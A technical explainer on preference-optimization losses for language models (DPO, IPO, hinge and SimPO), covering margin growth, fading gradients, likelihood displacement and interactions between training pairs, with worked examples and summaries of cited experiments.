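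Developers can also add the missing disagreement to the loss. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, lists a variant called cDPO, which treats each label as wrong with probability ε. The loss mixes the logistic losses for the recorded label and its opposite, so the margin now rests at log[(1 − ε)/ε]/β. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, that is 22 nats. This resting point comes from the developer's guess about label noise and is the same for every pair.

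### IPO's argument for a squared loss

The squared loss comes from IPO, short for Identity Preference Optimization, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed in October 2023 to deal with unanimous labels. They trace the problem to the way RLHF and DPO value a preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both methods maximize

the average of Ψ(q) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where q is the probability that a rater prefers the model's response to a comparison response, and Ψ(q) is the log-odds, log[q/(1 − q)]. On this scale, raising q from 50% to 73% is worth 1, and so is raising it from 99% to 99.6%. As q approaches 100%, Ψ(q) grows without limit and outweighs the KL penalty, however large β is.

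IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, which can't exceed 1. The KL penalty then always matters. With one label per pair, the new objective leads to the loss

(m − 1/(2β))²,

where m is the reference-relative margin. The factor of one half appears because each judgment enters the calculation in both orders. In one order the response that won has a target lead of 1/β, in the other order the target is zero, and the two average to 1/(2β). At β = 0.1 the target is 5 nats. Tang and colleagues write the loss as (βm − 1)², which doubles the target, so values of β from the two conventions are not comparable.

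Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate the difference with two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, where every rater prefers the same one. DPO's optimum gives the preferred response a probability of 1 at any β. IPO's optimum gives it σ(1/(2β)), which is 99.3% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10, so β again controls how far the policy moves from the reference.

They also trained small models that choose among three responses, A, B and C, using one label for each pair: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put all the probability on A at every β they tried. IPO stayed closer to the reference as β increased. With a uniform reference and β = 1, IPO's optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%.

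The squared loss has to trade pairs off against each other even when raters rank the responses consistently. If A leads B by the target and B leads C by the target, then A leads C by twice the target, and the squared loss penalizes the excess. The total loss over the three pairs is smallest when the two shorter leads are two thirds of the target and the longest is four thirds. A hinge loss with the same threshold can reach zero on all three pairs.

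Two further experiments in the paper are less convincing. The first is meant to show that DPO eliminates a response, C, that never wins a comparison, but the printed dataset compares only A with B, once in each direction, so neither DPO nor IPO would change C's score. In the second, which has four responses, DPO at β = 0.1 favoured a response that beat one rival 99% of the time and lost to the other two 75% of the time, while IPO favoured one that beat every rival 75% of the time. Resting points do not explain this result, because if training samples every pair equally often, both losses rank responses by average win rate at the optimum and should favour the second response. The sampling of pairs or incomplete training may explain the difference.

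None of these experiments uses a language model. The general argument doesn't depend on them, since it follows from the formula that a finite target gives a one-label pair a finite resting point.

One objection to IPO is that it sets the same target margin for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) points out that this holds back the margin on pairs with an obvious winner and pushes harder on pairs that are nearly tied. IPO's target is a scaled margin of one half, which in DPO's model predicts that 62% of raters prefer the chosen response, so IPO treats each label as evidence of a 62–38 split. Rho instead trains a separate reward model to estimate how strong each preference is, then gives near-ties more weight in the logistic loss and obvious pairs less. The weight changes only the size of each pair's gradient, so the loss on a pair with one label still has no minimum at a finite margin.

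IPO also sets a target for the difference between two scores. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* notes that IPO keeps the ratio of the two responses' probabilities close to the reference model's ratio, but does not keep each probability close to its own reference value.

### What happens past the target

Tang and colleagues divide preference losses by their tails, meaning their slope at wide margins. In the first group, the loss keeps falling as the margin widens, and the upward push on the margin shrinks but never reaches zero. In the second, the push stops or reverses. The table lists the upward push on the scaled margin βm for one label. Negative numbers mean a downward push.

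| Loss | Formula, u = βm | Push at u = 0 | Push at u = 2 | Push at u = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−u)) | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Exponential | e^(−u) | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^u)² | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − u) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − u)² | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | (u − 1)² | 2 | −2 | −8 |

The first three losses form one group and the last three form the other. SimPO belongs with the logistic loss because its target margin shifts the curve without changing the tail. Tang and colleagues conclude that the second group restrains the model more strongly at a given β, and that the logistic loss needs a higher β for the same restraint.

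Their expansion of the losses around a margin of zero gives a rough size for this difference. Near zero, the logistic loss is approximately log 2 − u/2 + u²/8, a parabola with its minimum at u = 2, while the squared loss has its minimum at u = 1. Early in training, the logistic loss at a given β therefore resembles a squared loss at half that β. The resemblance ends as u approaches 2, where the parabola turns upward but the logistic loss keeps falling. The method doesn't work for the hinge loss, which is a straight line at zero and has a corner at its threshold.

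Within the second group, the hinge and squared losses differ once a margin exceeds the target. Suppose the target is 1 and an update raises a pair's margin to 1.3. With β = 1, the squared loss pushes the margin back down with a strength of 0.6, while the hinge loss leaves it there. In the earlier calculation with disagreeing raters, the hinge loss did bring margins back to 1, but only because of the minority's labels. A pair with a single label has no minority label, so updates on other pairs can raise its margin without the hinge loss pushing it back down.

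Pulling margins back to the target isn't always desirable. A model may separate a pair widely because it has learned something general from other pairs, and a squared loss penalizes the wide margin anyway. ξ-DPO, for example, did far better on Llama-3 when it ignored pairs with margins above the target than when it pulled those margins back.

### How margins grow over time

A loss without a resting point matters only if training lasts long enough for margins to grow large. To estimate how fast they grow, we can treat training as continuous and follow a single pair with one label, starting from a margin of zero. We write c for the speed at which the margin rises under a push of one. This speed depends on the learning rate and on how sensitive the margin is to the model's parameters, but we assume it stays constant.

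The logistic loss pushes on the margin with a strength of β · σ(−βm), so

dm/dt = cβ / (1 + e^(βm)).

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^(βm) and integrating gives

e^(βm) + βm = 1 + cβ²t.

Once the exponential dominates, the margin m after training time t is approximately log(cβ²t)/β. This growth is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in training time adds 2.3/β to the margin, or 23 nats at β = 0.1.

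For the hinge loss max(0, δ − m), the push is 1 until the margin reaches the threshold, so m grows as ct up to δ and then stays there. The library version, max(0, 1 − βm), has the same shape but a push of β, so its margin grows as cβt up to 1/β. The next table uses the library version and measures time in multiples of the time this version takes to reach its threshold. The squared loss is (βm − 1)², and β is 0.1 throughout.

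| Time | Hinge, nats | Squared, nats | Logistic, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 21.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 10.0 | 45.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10.0 | 69.0 |

In a short run, the logistic loss produces the smallest margin, even though it has no resting point. Its gradient weight starts at half the hinge's, and its margin is less than half as wide when the hinge reaches its threshold. The logistic margin later overtakes the hinge's and keeps growing slowly. Its gradient weight does not fall to 0.01 until the margin reaches 46 nats.

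The same steps for SimPO give e^(βm − γ) + βm = e^(−γ) + cβ²t, so for large t, m is about [γ + log(cβ²t)]/β. The target margin therefore makes m larger by about γ/β than it would be under the same loss with γ = 0, but m still grows only logarithmically in t.

Real training differs from this picture because other pairs also move the margin, c changes as the model changes, and developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end. If the weights of all pairs shrink together, Adam can also restore much of the lost step size, and margins may then grow faster than logarithmically.

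### When noise overtakes the push

Kruzhilov asks when the growth of a pair's margin becomes too slow to matter. Each training step raises the margin by roughly

η · g² · β · σ(−βm),

where η is the learning rate and g is the length of the margin's gradient with respect to the parameters. Random variation between batches also moves the margin. In this model, the pair stalls once the systematic part, the drift, drops below the size ε of the random part. Writing τ for ε/(ηg²), the condition is β · σ(−βm) = τ, which gives a stopping margin of

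m = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1).

The formula applies only when β is above 2τ. Below that, the initial push of β/2 is smaller than the noise, so the pair's margin never starts to grow. As β increases past 2τ, the stopping margin rises to a peak at β ≈ 4.6τ and then falls.

Kruzhilov tested this by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a preference dataset called HelpSteer3. The runs used plain gradient descent, which does not hide the effect of β as Adam does. The best fit for τ was about 0.0006. The formula then gives these stopping margins:

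| β | Stopping margin, nats |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 425 |
| 0.003 | 462 |
| 0.01 | 275 |
| 0.1 | 51 |

These are upper limits for an idealized pair. Measured margins were lower but followed the predicted shape. A smaller β is supposed to let the model move further from its reference model, but below the peak it had the opposite effect, and at very small β the model hardly moved. KL divergence from the reference model was 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01.

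Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same sweep that the formula is meant to explain, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The stalling condition is also approximate. Random movements tend to cancel over many steps while a steady drift accumulates, so a drift smaller than the noise can still widen the margin in a long enough run. Kruzhilov describes τ as combining noise, learning-rate decay and limited training time, and calls the result a coarse description of where training stops.

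Even so, the analysis explains why logistic training ends at finite margins. The final margin depends on the learning rate, the noise and the length of the run, which developers don't normally choose with the margin in mind. Under the same conditions, the gradient of a hinge loss with respect to the margin doesn't shrink as the margin approaches the threshold δ, so a pair whose margin starts to grow should reach δ if training lasts long enough.

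The margin m at which a logistic run has stopped can't be read from its loss, because the loss depends only on the product βm. A run with half the β can have the same loss at twice the margin. In one of Kruzhilov's comparisons, two runs with β at 0.01 and 0.02 had almost identical validation losses, but their KL divergence differed by a factor of about three and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 points.

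Kruzhilov proposes dividing the DPO loss by β, which removes the dead zone at small β and the peak. The stopping margin then keeps growing as β shrinks. At β = 0, the loss becomes a straight line, −m/2, whose gradient is the same at every margin. That version trained less stably than any version with a positive β.

### The case against fading gradients

Two papers from 2026 treat a fading gradient as a defect, though so far it has looked like a partial safeguard. Their reason is that the model may still have something to learn from a pair whose gradient has faded.

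Mouiche and Bahi (2026) object in *Gradient-Gated DPO* that the same gradient weight applies to both responses. Suppose training has lowered the rejected response's log-probability by 40 nats and left the chosen one's unchanged. At β = 0.1 the scaled margin is 4 and the weight is only 0.018, so training now does little to raise the chosen response's probability, even though it has not risen at all.

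The proposed remedy, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's change in log-probability by a gate between 0 and 1 before computing the margin. The gate approaches 0 as the probabilities of the rejected response's tokens become very low. With the gate at 0.5, the scaled margin in the example falls to 2 and the chosen response's weight rises to 0.119. The rejected response's weight is half of that, 0.060, still more than three times what plain DPO would give it in the same state. The gate can never reach 0, so the gradient still fades eventually, but later than with plain DPO.

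Mouiche and Bahi tracked the average gradient weight in eight combinations of model and dataset. For Pythia-410M, a very small model, the weight fell by 43.5% under DPO and by about 25% with a gate. Gating slowed the decline in seven of the eight combinations. In the eighth, where the weight had barely declined under DPO, it fell faster with one version of the gate.

Mouiche and Bahi acknowledge that slower fading is not in itself an improvement. The best evidence of a benefit comes from the Pythia-410M run, where the chosen response gained 1.2 nats with a gate but lost 11.9 under DPO. The gate also changes the balance between the two responses, though, so the gain can't be credited to the lasting gradient alone. The margin grew by 8.5 nats with the gate and by 14.5 under DPO. Under IPO, which has no gate, the margin also grew by 8.5 nats and the chosen response lost only 1.0, so a finite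 target achieved much of the same effect.

The evidence on response quality is limited. Gated models won between 52.0% and 68.7% of comparisons with their ungated versions, with GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 as judges. All 32 results favoured gating, but they come from the same 30 prompts. A win rate from 30 independent comparisons has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

The other paper makes a broader complaint. Wang (2026), in *Group Orthogonalized Policy Optimization*, argues that methods built on KL divergence lose their gradient as the model becomes confident and therefore stop improving too early. The proposed method, GOPO, is a form of reinforcement learning that uses groups of sampled responses instead of preference pairs. For each response it computes an advantage A, the response's reward minus the group's average, and minimizes

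−Aρ + (μ/2)(ρ − 1)²,

where ρ is the response's probability divided by its probability before the update, and μ is a constant. The gradient is μ(ρ − ρ*), with ρ* = 1 + A/μ. It grows in proportion to the distance from ρ* and is zero only there. With μ = 0.5, the value in the experiments, a response with an advantage of 0.5 has a target of twice its old probability.

The argument relies partly on a mistake about DPO. Wang gives the size of DPO's gradient as βσ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which approaches zero for very negative margins as well as very positive ones. The correct expression, βσ(−βm), approaches zero only for pairs the model already ranks correctly.

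In the experiment, Wang trained Qwen3-1.7B on a small set of mathematics problems and tested it on 100 harder ones. The model solved 47% of them when trained with GOPO, and 44% with either GRPO or DAPO, which both clip ρ and so cut off the gradient when ρ moves too far. With GSPO, a third clipping method, it solved 48%. Differences of three or four problems in 100 could be due to chance, and GOPO's larger gradients did not give it the best score. The experiment did not include DPO or any other loss on preference pairs.

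GOPO's loss has a definite resting point, and a bounded version gives no gradient to responses that it has already suppressed. Wang objects to a gradient that fades before the model reaches its target, not to stopping itself. A hinge loss avoids this problem by keeping a constant weight up to its threshold.

Mouiche and Bahi's objection applies more directly to the hinge. If the rejected response's log-probability falls by 10 nats while the chosen response's stays the same, the library hinge at β = 0.1 reaches its threshold, and the gradient on the chosen response is zero.

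## How a margin can grow while the chosen response becomes less likely

A pair can also reach its threshold while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response loses probability faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this **likelihood displacement**. It occurs when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses.

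*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an extreme case in which GPT-2 Medium, a small, old model, was trained with DPO on 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs. The figures are average log-probabilities in nats.

| Epoch | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The margin grew by 117 nats while the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 61. More than half of that drop came in the first 100 epochs, when the margin had grown by only 42 nats, so stopping there would have prevented less than half of it.

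### The gradient condition

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out when the chosen response falls. Write g_w for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, and g_l for the rejected response's (w and l stand for winner and loser). For a loss on the difference between the two log-probabilities, one training step moves the parameters by

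ηk(g_w − g_l),

where η is the learning rate and k is a number set by the loss. In DPO, k is βσ(−βm). In SLiC's hinge loss, k is 1 below the threshold and 0 above it.

If the step is small, each log-probability changes by the dot product of its own gradient with this movement:

- chosen: ηk(‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)
- rejected: ηk(g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

The term ‖g_w‖² is the increase in the chosen response from the upward push on it. The term g_w·g_l is the decrease from the downward push on the rejected response, which also affects the chosen response because both depend on the same parameters. The chosen response therefore becomes less likely whenever g_w·g_l is greater than ‖g_w‖². Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the margin, ηk‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so the margin grows even if both responses become less likely.

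Suppose ‖g_w‖² = 1, ‖g_l‖² = 3 and g_w·g_l = 1.5. With ηk = 1, the chosen response's log-probability changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the rejected one's by 1.5 − 3 = −1.5, so the margin grows by 1 nat. The next table compares this case with three others, all scaled to a margin increase of 1 nat.

| ‖g_w‖² | ‖g_l‖² | g_w·g_l | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
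| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.2 | −5 | −6 |

In the third row both responses become more likely, which is a problem if the rejected response is dangerous. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling between the two responses **gradient entanglement**.

The loss affects only k, which is positive for every pair whose margin is still being pushed wider. Replacing a logistic loss with a hinge therefore changes how fast the chosen response's likelihood changes, but not whether it rises or falls. The condition is only approximate under the Adam optimizer, which rescales each parameter separately. Razin and colleagues reach the same result in a more detailed model of training. Their theorems cover DPO, IPO and SLiC's hinge, and the slope of the loss appears in each only as a multiplier.

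A hinge can still limit how far the chosen response's log-probability falls. In the second row, it falls by half a nat for each nat the margin gains, so a threshold of 10 nats stops the fall after 5. A logistic loss that carried the margin to 69 nats, as in the earlier calculation at β = 0.1, would lower it by 34.5. But the limit may be loose. In the fourth row, where the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, the chosen response can lose 50 nats before the margin reaches a threshold of 10.

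The limit also applies only to changes caused by a pair's own updates. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that updates on one pair changed the probabilities of related responses in other pairs, and suggested this as a possible cause of displacement.

### Length normalization and supervised terms

The direction can change if the loss pushes the two responses with different weights. If it pushes the chosen response up with weight a and the rejected one down with weight b, the chosen response rises when

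g_w·g_l < (a/b)‖g_w‖².

Length normalization divides each push by the response's number of tokens, so a/b is the rejected response's length divided by the chosen one's. With the numbers from the worked example, the chosen response becomes more likely if the rejected one is twice as long, because a/b is then 2, which is greater than 1.5. It becomes less likely if the chosen response is twice as long, because a/b is then 0.5. If the lengths are equal, normalization doesn't change whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely.

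In real models, longer responses often have larger gradients too, and dividing by length offsets this. Yuan and colleagues conclude that SimPO is more likely than DPO to raise the chosen response's likelihood and lower the rejected one's when their lengths differ greatly. SimPO doesn't guarantee this result, and the chosen responses' likelihood fell in Meng and colleagues' experiments with high target margins.

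A supervised term on the chosen response increases a and leaves b unchanged. In SLiC-HF with λ = 1, a pair below the threshold has a = 2 and b = 1. In the worked example, the log-probability of the chosen response then rises by 0.5 nats and that of the rejected response does not change.

Yuan and colleagues also propose dividing each gradient by its own norm, ‖g_w‖ or ‖g_l‖. To first order, an update then never makes the chosen response less likely or the rejected one more likely, whatever the angle between the gradients. This would work with either a hinge or a logistic loss.

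### Which losses lower the chosen response

To compare losses, Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B chat models on pairs of Reddit summaries for one epoch. With DPO, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected summaries tended to fall. SimPO and IPO lowered the average log-probability per token of both summaries, so IPO's finite target did not prevent displacement.

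With SLiC-HF, the chosen summaries became more likely. The supervised term probably caused this, because Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO, not the method of Yang and colleagues with the same initials), which combines a logistic loss with the same kind of term, also made them more likely. The experiment did not include a hinge loss without a supervised term, which would have separated the effect of the hinge loss from that of the supervised term.

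Displacement also occurs outside the training pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that DPO lowered the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected responses on a test set. *ACPO* (2026) found displacement in models that take images as well as text. Under DPO, the chosen response's score rose briefly and then declined, markedly after step 1,000. A threshold might help here by stopping training on a pair before the decline. ACPO instead constrains the two responses differently, so that most of the change occurs in the rejected one.

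### Similar responses

The chosen response is most likely to lose probability when g_w·g_l is large. Yuan and colleagues attribute this partly to words that the two responses share. For example, a prompt might contain a cheerful message, with "Positive sentiment" as the chosen response and "Negative sentiment" as the rejected one. Training makes "Positive" more likely and "Negative" less likely, as intended. But "sentiment" appears in both responses, so the loss raises its probability after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative".

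These two pushes need not cancel. Suppose the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative". The push on a word is proportional to one minus its probability, so the downward push is twice as large as the upward one (0.2 against 0.1). If the model handles the two contexts in much the same way, "sentiment" becomes less likely in both. Each further shared word adds to this drop in probability, which can eventually outweigh the gain on "Positive".

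Yuan and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 small on responses of this kind. The chosen response gained probability when it was a single word. It lost probability when a shared word followed, and lost more when the shared ending was longer. In the runs with shared endings, however, the measured gradients met the condition for the chosen response to become more likely. They suspect that the small-step approximation was too rough. The condition explains the mechanism but may not predict the result of a particular run.

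Counting shared words is also a poor way to find the pairs that cause displacement in ordinary data. Razin and colleagues compared it with a measure based on the model's internal representations. They add up the representations at each token of a response, giving a vector H_w for the chosen response and H_l for the rejected one, and compute

H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖².

This measure is the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It uses the same comparison as the gradient condition, but with representations instead of gradients, and requires only one pass of the model over the data.

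Razin and colleagues sorted a preference dataset by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group with DPO. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, and in the groups with low scores it rose. When they instead sorted the pairs by the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, the probability of the chosen responses rose in almost every group. Results with IPO were similar.

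### When displacement changes what the model does

A fall in the chosen response's probability does no harm if the lost probability goes to equally good responses. Razin and colleagues call this shift benign displacement, and they call it catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse responses. They demonstrated both with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Each run used one prompt and a pair of one-word answers. The table gives the chosen word's probability before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs.

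| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen | Some of the words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space; "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

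Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make it say "Yes". As a simplified example, suppose the model places words on a scale of negativity, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 1.5. To separate "No" from "Never", training can shift the model's internal state towards less negative words. This lowers the score of "Never" the most, so the margin grows, but it also lowers the score of "No" and raises the score of "Yes".

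The same thing happened on a larger scale in safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write pairs of responses to unsafe prompts and labelled refusals as better than answers that complied. They then trained the models on these pairs with DPO to make them refuse more often, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on the test prompts.

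In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training the model to prefer one refusal over another made refusals in general less likely. Using a model's own outputs as training data seemed to keep SLiC stable, but here it produced many pairs whose two responses were too similar.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised term also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. These experiments did not include a hinge loss. The gradient condition implies that a hinge loss would have the same gradient direction on each pair until that pair reached its threshold, so any protection would depend on how low the threshold was.

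### Whether a falling likelihood is a fault

We should expect the log-probability of the chosen responses to fall somewhat. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on these responses first, so they resemble samples from it. Rafailov and colleagues point out that, for such samples, the average of log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] is approximately −KL(π_ref ‖ π). A KL divergence is never negative, so any change to the model tends to lower the average log-probability of the chosen responses. In their experiments, quality at first improved as this average fell, and declined only later.

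*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that a fall in the chosen response's probability can be part of what the model has to learn. Chosen responses are often close to the responses the reference model gives the highest probability. If people's preferences depend on many different qualities, learning them may move probability away from those responses and spread it over a wider range.

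This explanation does not fit every run. In Mouiche and Bahi's Pythia-410M run, DPO made the chosen responses less likely, but the log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.9 nats, so probability became more concentrated instead of spreading out.

Other researchers still treat displacement as a defect to remove. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue for methods that train directly on pairs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tries to fix it by replacing the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with other measures of distance from the reference model. The two positions are compatible, because a moderate fall in the chosen response's probability may accompany improvement in general chat, where many answers are acceptable, and still be dangerous when the probability shifts to a harmful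 answer. Razin and colleagues make a similar point about mathematics, where few responses are correct and almost any displacement is harmful.

### Where the probability goes

When a one-word answer loses most of its probability, other words must gain it, but a long response has almost none to lose. The typical chosen response in the GPT-2 experiment had a log-probability of −247 nats, which is a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷, so the model would never have written it anyway. The drop in its probability matters because similar texts, which the model might write, probably become less likely too, and the loss does not specify what should replace them.

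One theory is that the probability taken from rejected responses goes to the outputs that were already most likely. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* calls this the squeezing effect and uses it to explain why long DPO runs make even the desired responses less likely. A model turns its scores for all possible next tokens into probabilities that add up to one. Training the model to make one token less likely raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the score of a token at 60% rises twelve times as much as that of a token at 5%.

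Razin and colleagues argue that this explanation is incomplete. In the simplest case, with one-token responses and fixed internal representations, the upward push on the chosen token lowers the other tokens' scores by exactly as much as the downward push raises them, so the chosen token always gains probability. Displacement therefore requires either changes in the representations or longer responses, where tokens in one context affect those in another.

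The Pythia-410M run shows the pattern the theory describes, whatever its cause. The most likely output gained probability, while responses unrelated to the pair lost 27.6 nats under DPO. They lost 7.8 nats under IPO, so a finite target reduced this side effect but did not remove it.

### Many solutions with the same loss

Rafailov and colleagues give a more general reason why probability can go to responses outside the data. A preference loss depends only on differences between log-probabilities. Lowering the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, and the freed probability can go to a response nobody has judged. Since any dataset covers a tiny fraction of the possible responses, infinitely many solutions can be equally good, including some that favour responses absent from the data.

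Their example has one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. The data contain two contradictory judgments, that A beats B and that B beats A. If the reference model treats A and B alike, DPO's loss is lowest when the trained model does too. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 achieve this, but so do 0, 0 and 1, where the model always answers with C. (Strictly, A and B need equal probabilities just above zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.)

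With a hinge loss, the example does not need contradictory labels. Suppose the data contain only the judgment that A beats B, the threshold is 1 nat, and the reference model gives all three responses equal probability.

| Trained model | A | B | C | Margin | Hinge loss | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours A | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Favours C | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.9996 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.09 |

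In both rows A is three times as likely as B, so the pair has passed the threshold and the hinge loss has zero gradient. If training reaches the second model, the loss will not change it. RLHF's KL penalty would penalise the second model more than the first.

Such solutions exist, but training may not find them. To test this, Rafailov and colleagues built a small decision tree in which a response is a sequence of three choices, each with three options. They fine-tuned a small recurrent neural network on three of the 27 sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of those three. They tested the DPO, IPO and reference-relative hinge losses, each at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

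All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, usually to only a few of them. The two sequences in the preference pair could lose most of their probability, but results varied between runs, and in one DPO run the chosen sequence kept much of its probability. For the hinge loss, the trends were similar at all three values of β, which correspond to thresholds of 100, 10 and 2 nats. A low threshold therefore did not clearly prevent the shift, at least in this deliberately extreme test with one pair and a tiny model.

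### Margins on the data and KL divergence

The second model in the table meets the hinge loss's margin threshold and still has the higher KL divergence because the hinge loss does not include C. Tang and colleagues explain the same gap for language models. When they expand smooth losses around a margin of zero, the squared term penalizes wide margins, which restrains the model only on the responses in the dataset. They show that the gradient of the KL divergence has the same form as the gradient of this penalty, except that the responses come from the model being trained and so change as the model changes.

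The hinge loss has no such penalty. It restrains the model because its gradient is zero once a pair's margin reaches the threshold, but it too acts only on pairs in the dataset. If the model rarely writes responses like those, the pairs' margins can stay small while the model's output changes a lot.

Tang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a reference distribution made of three bell curves. The trained distribution is a copy that can only slide left or right. The squared penalty and the KL divergence are both zero when the copy has not moved. But the squared penalty, measured on data from a different distribution, also has low points far from that position. Gradient descent on the penalty can settle at one of these and leave the KL divergence high.

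Tang and colleagues then tracked half the average squared margin and the KL divergence while training a language model to summarize, using the squared loss. The two rose together while the model was near its reference, but the link weakened as the model moved away, especially at small β. Over the range where the link was still strong, half the average squared margin rose from about 0.03 to 3, and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 32 nats. They describe the KL divergence as varying ten times as much, which is true in absolute terms, but both grew about a hundredfold.

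When the KL divergence had reached roughly 30, half the squared margin was 3, so a typical margin was only about 2.5 nats. The hinge loss in training libraries commonly uses a threshold of 10 nats, so it would still push the two responses in such a pair further apart.

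## What keeps pushing after a pair is satisfied

Once a pair's margin reaches the threshold δ, the hinge loss for that pair has zero gradient. The margin can still move, because each update changes the whole model. These updates may come from other pairs, a supervised term or new pairs that the model generates during training. The optimizer also carries earlier gradients into later steps.

### Pairs share parameters

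Write m_i for the margin of pair i and w_j for the gradient weight of pair j. One small step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes m_i by about

η · Σ_j w_j (∇m_i · ∇m_j),

where ∇m_i is the gradient of the margin with respect to the parameters. The dot product, or overlap, is positive if raising one margin also raises the other. With a hinge loss, w_j is 1 for pairs below the threshold and 0 for the rest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, use the same overlap to measure a training pair's influence on held-out pairs. For SLiC, this influence is exactly zero once the pair has met its margin. A satisfied pair therefore stops affecting the others, but they can still affect it.

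Take a model with two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, both starting at zero, with η = 1 and δ = 10 nats. Pair A's margin is 2θ₁ and pair B's is 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂, so their overlap is 2 × 0.5 = 1. An update on B alone raises B's margin by 0.5 and A's by 1.

| Updates so far | Margin of A | Margin of B | Pairs below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | A and B |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | B |
| 9 | 17 | 6.5 | B |
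| 16 | 24 | 10 | none |

Pair A gained 14 of its 24 nats after its own loss had reached zero. Those 14 nats multiply the odds of its chosen response by a further factor of 1.2 million.

Pair C now replaces B and has margin −0.5θ₁ + θ₂. Each update on C alone raises C's margin by 1.25 and, because C's overlap with A is −1, lowers A's by 1.

| Updates so far | Margin of A | Margin of C | Pairs below the threshold |
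|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | A and C |
| 4 | 12 | 1 | C |
| 7 | 9 | 4.75 | A and C |
| 8 | 12 | 5 | C |
| 11 | 9 | 8.75 | A and C |
| 12 | 12 | 9 | C |
| 13 | 11 | 10.25 | none |

Pair A's margin falls below the threshold twice, and each time the hinge loss gives the pair a nonzero gradient again. A logistic loss would have kept pushing the margin up throughout the decline, though only weakly.

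Zhang and colleagues saw both effects in real models. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B with DPO on 5,000 pairs, sorted the pairs into thirds by influence, and continued training on each third separately. With the most influential third, the average margin on held-out pairs kept rising, but the held-out loss fell and then rose. They attribute this to a few margins growing very wide while many others shrank. These experiments used DPO, but the overlap between two pairs depends on the model and the score, not on the shape of the loss.

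### Hard and mislabelled pairs

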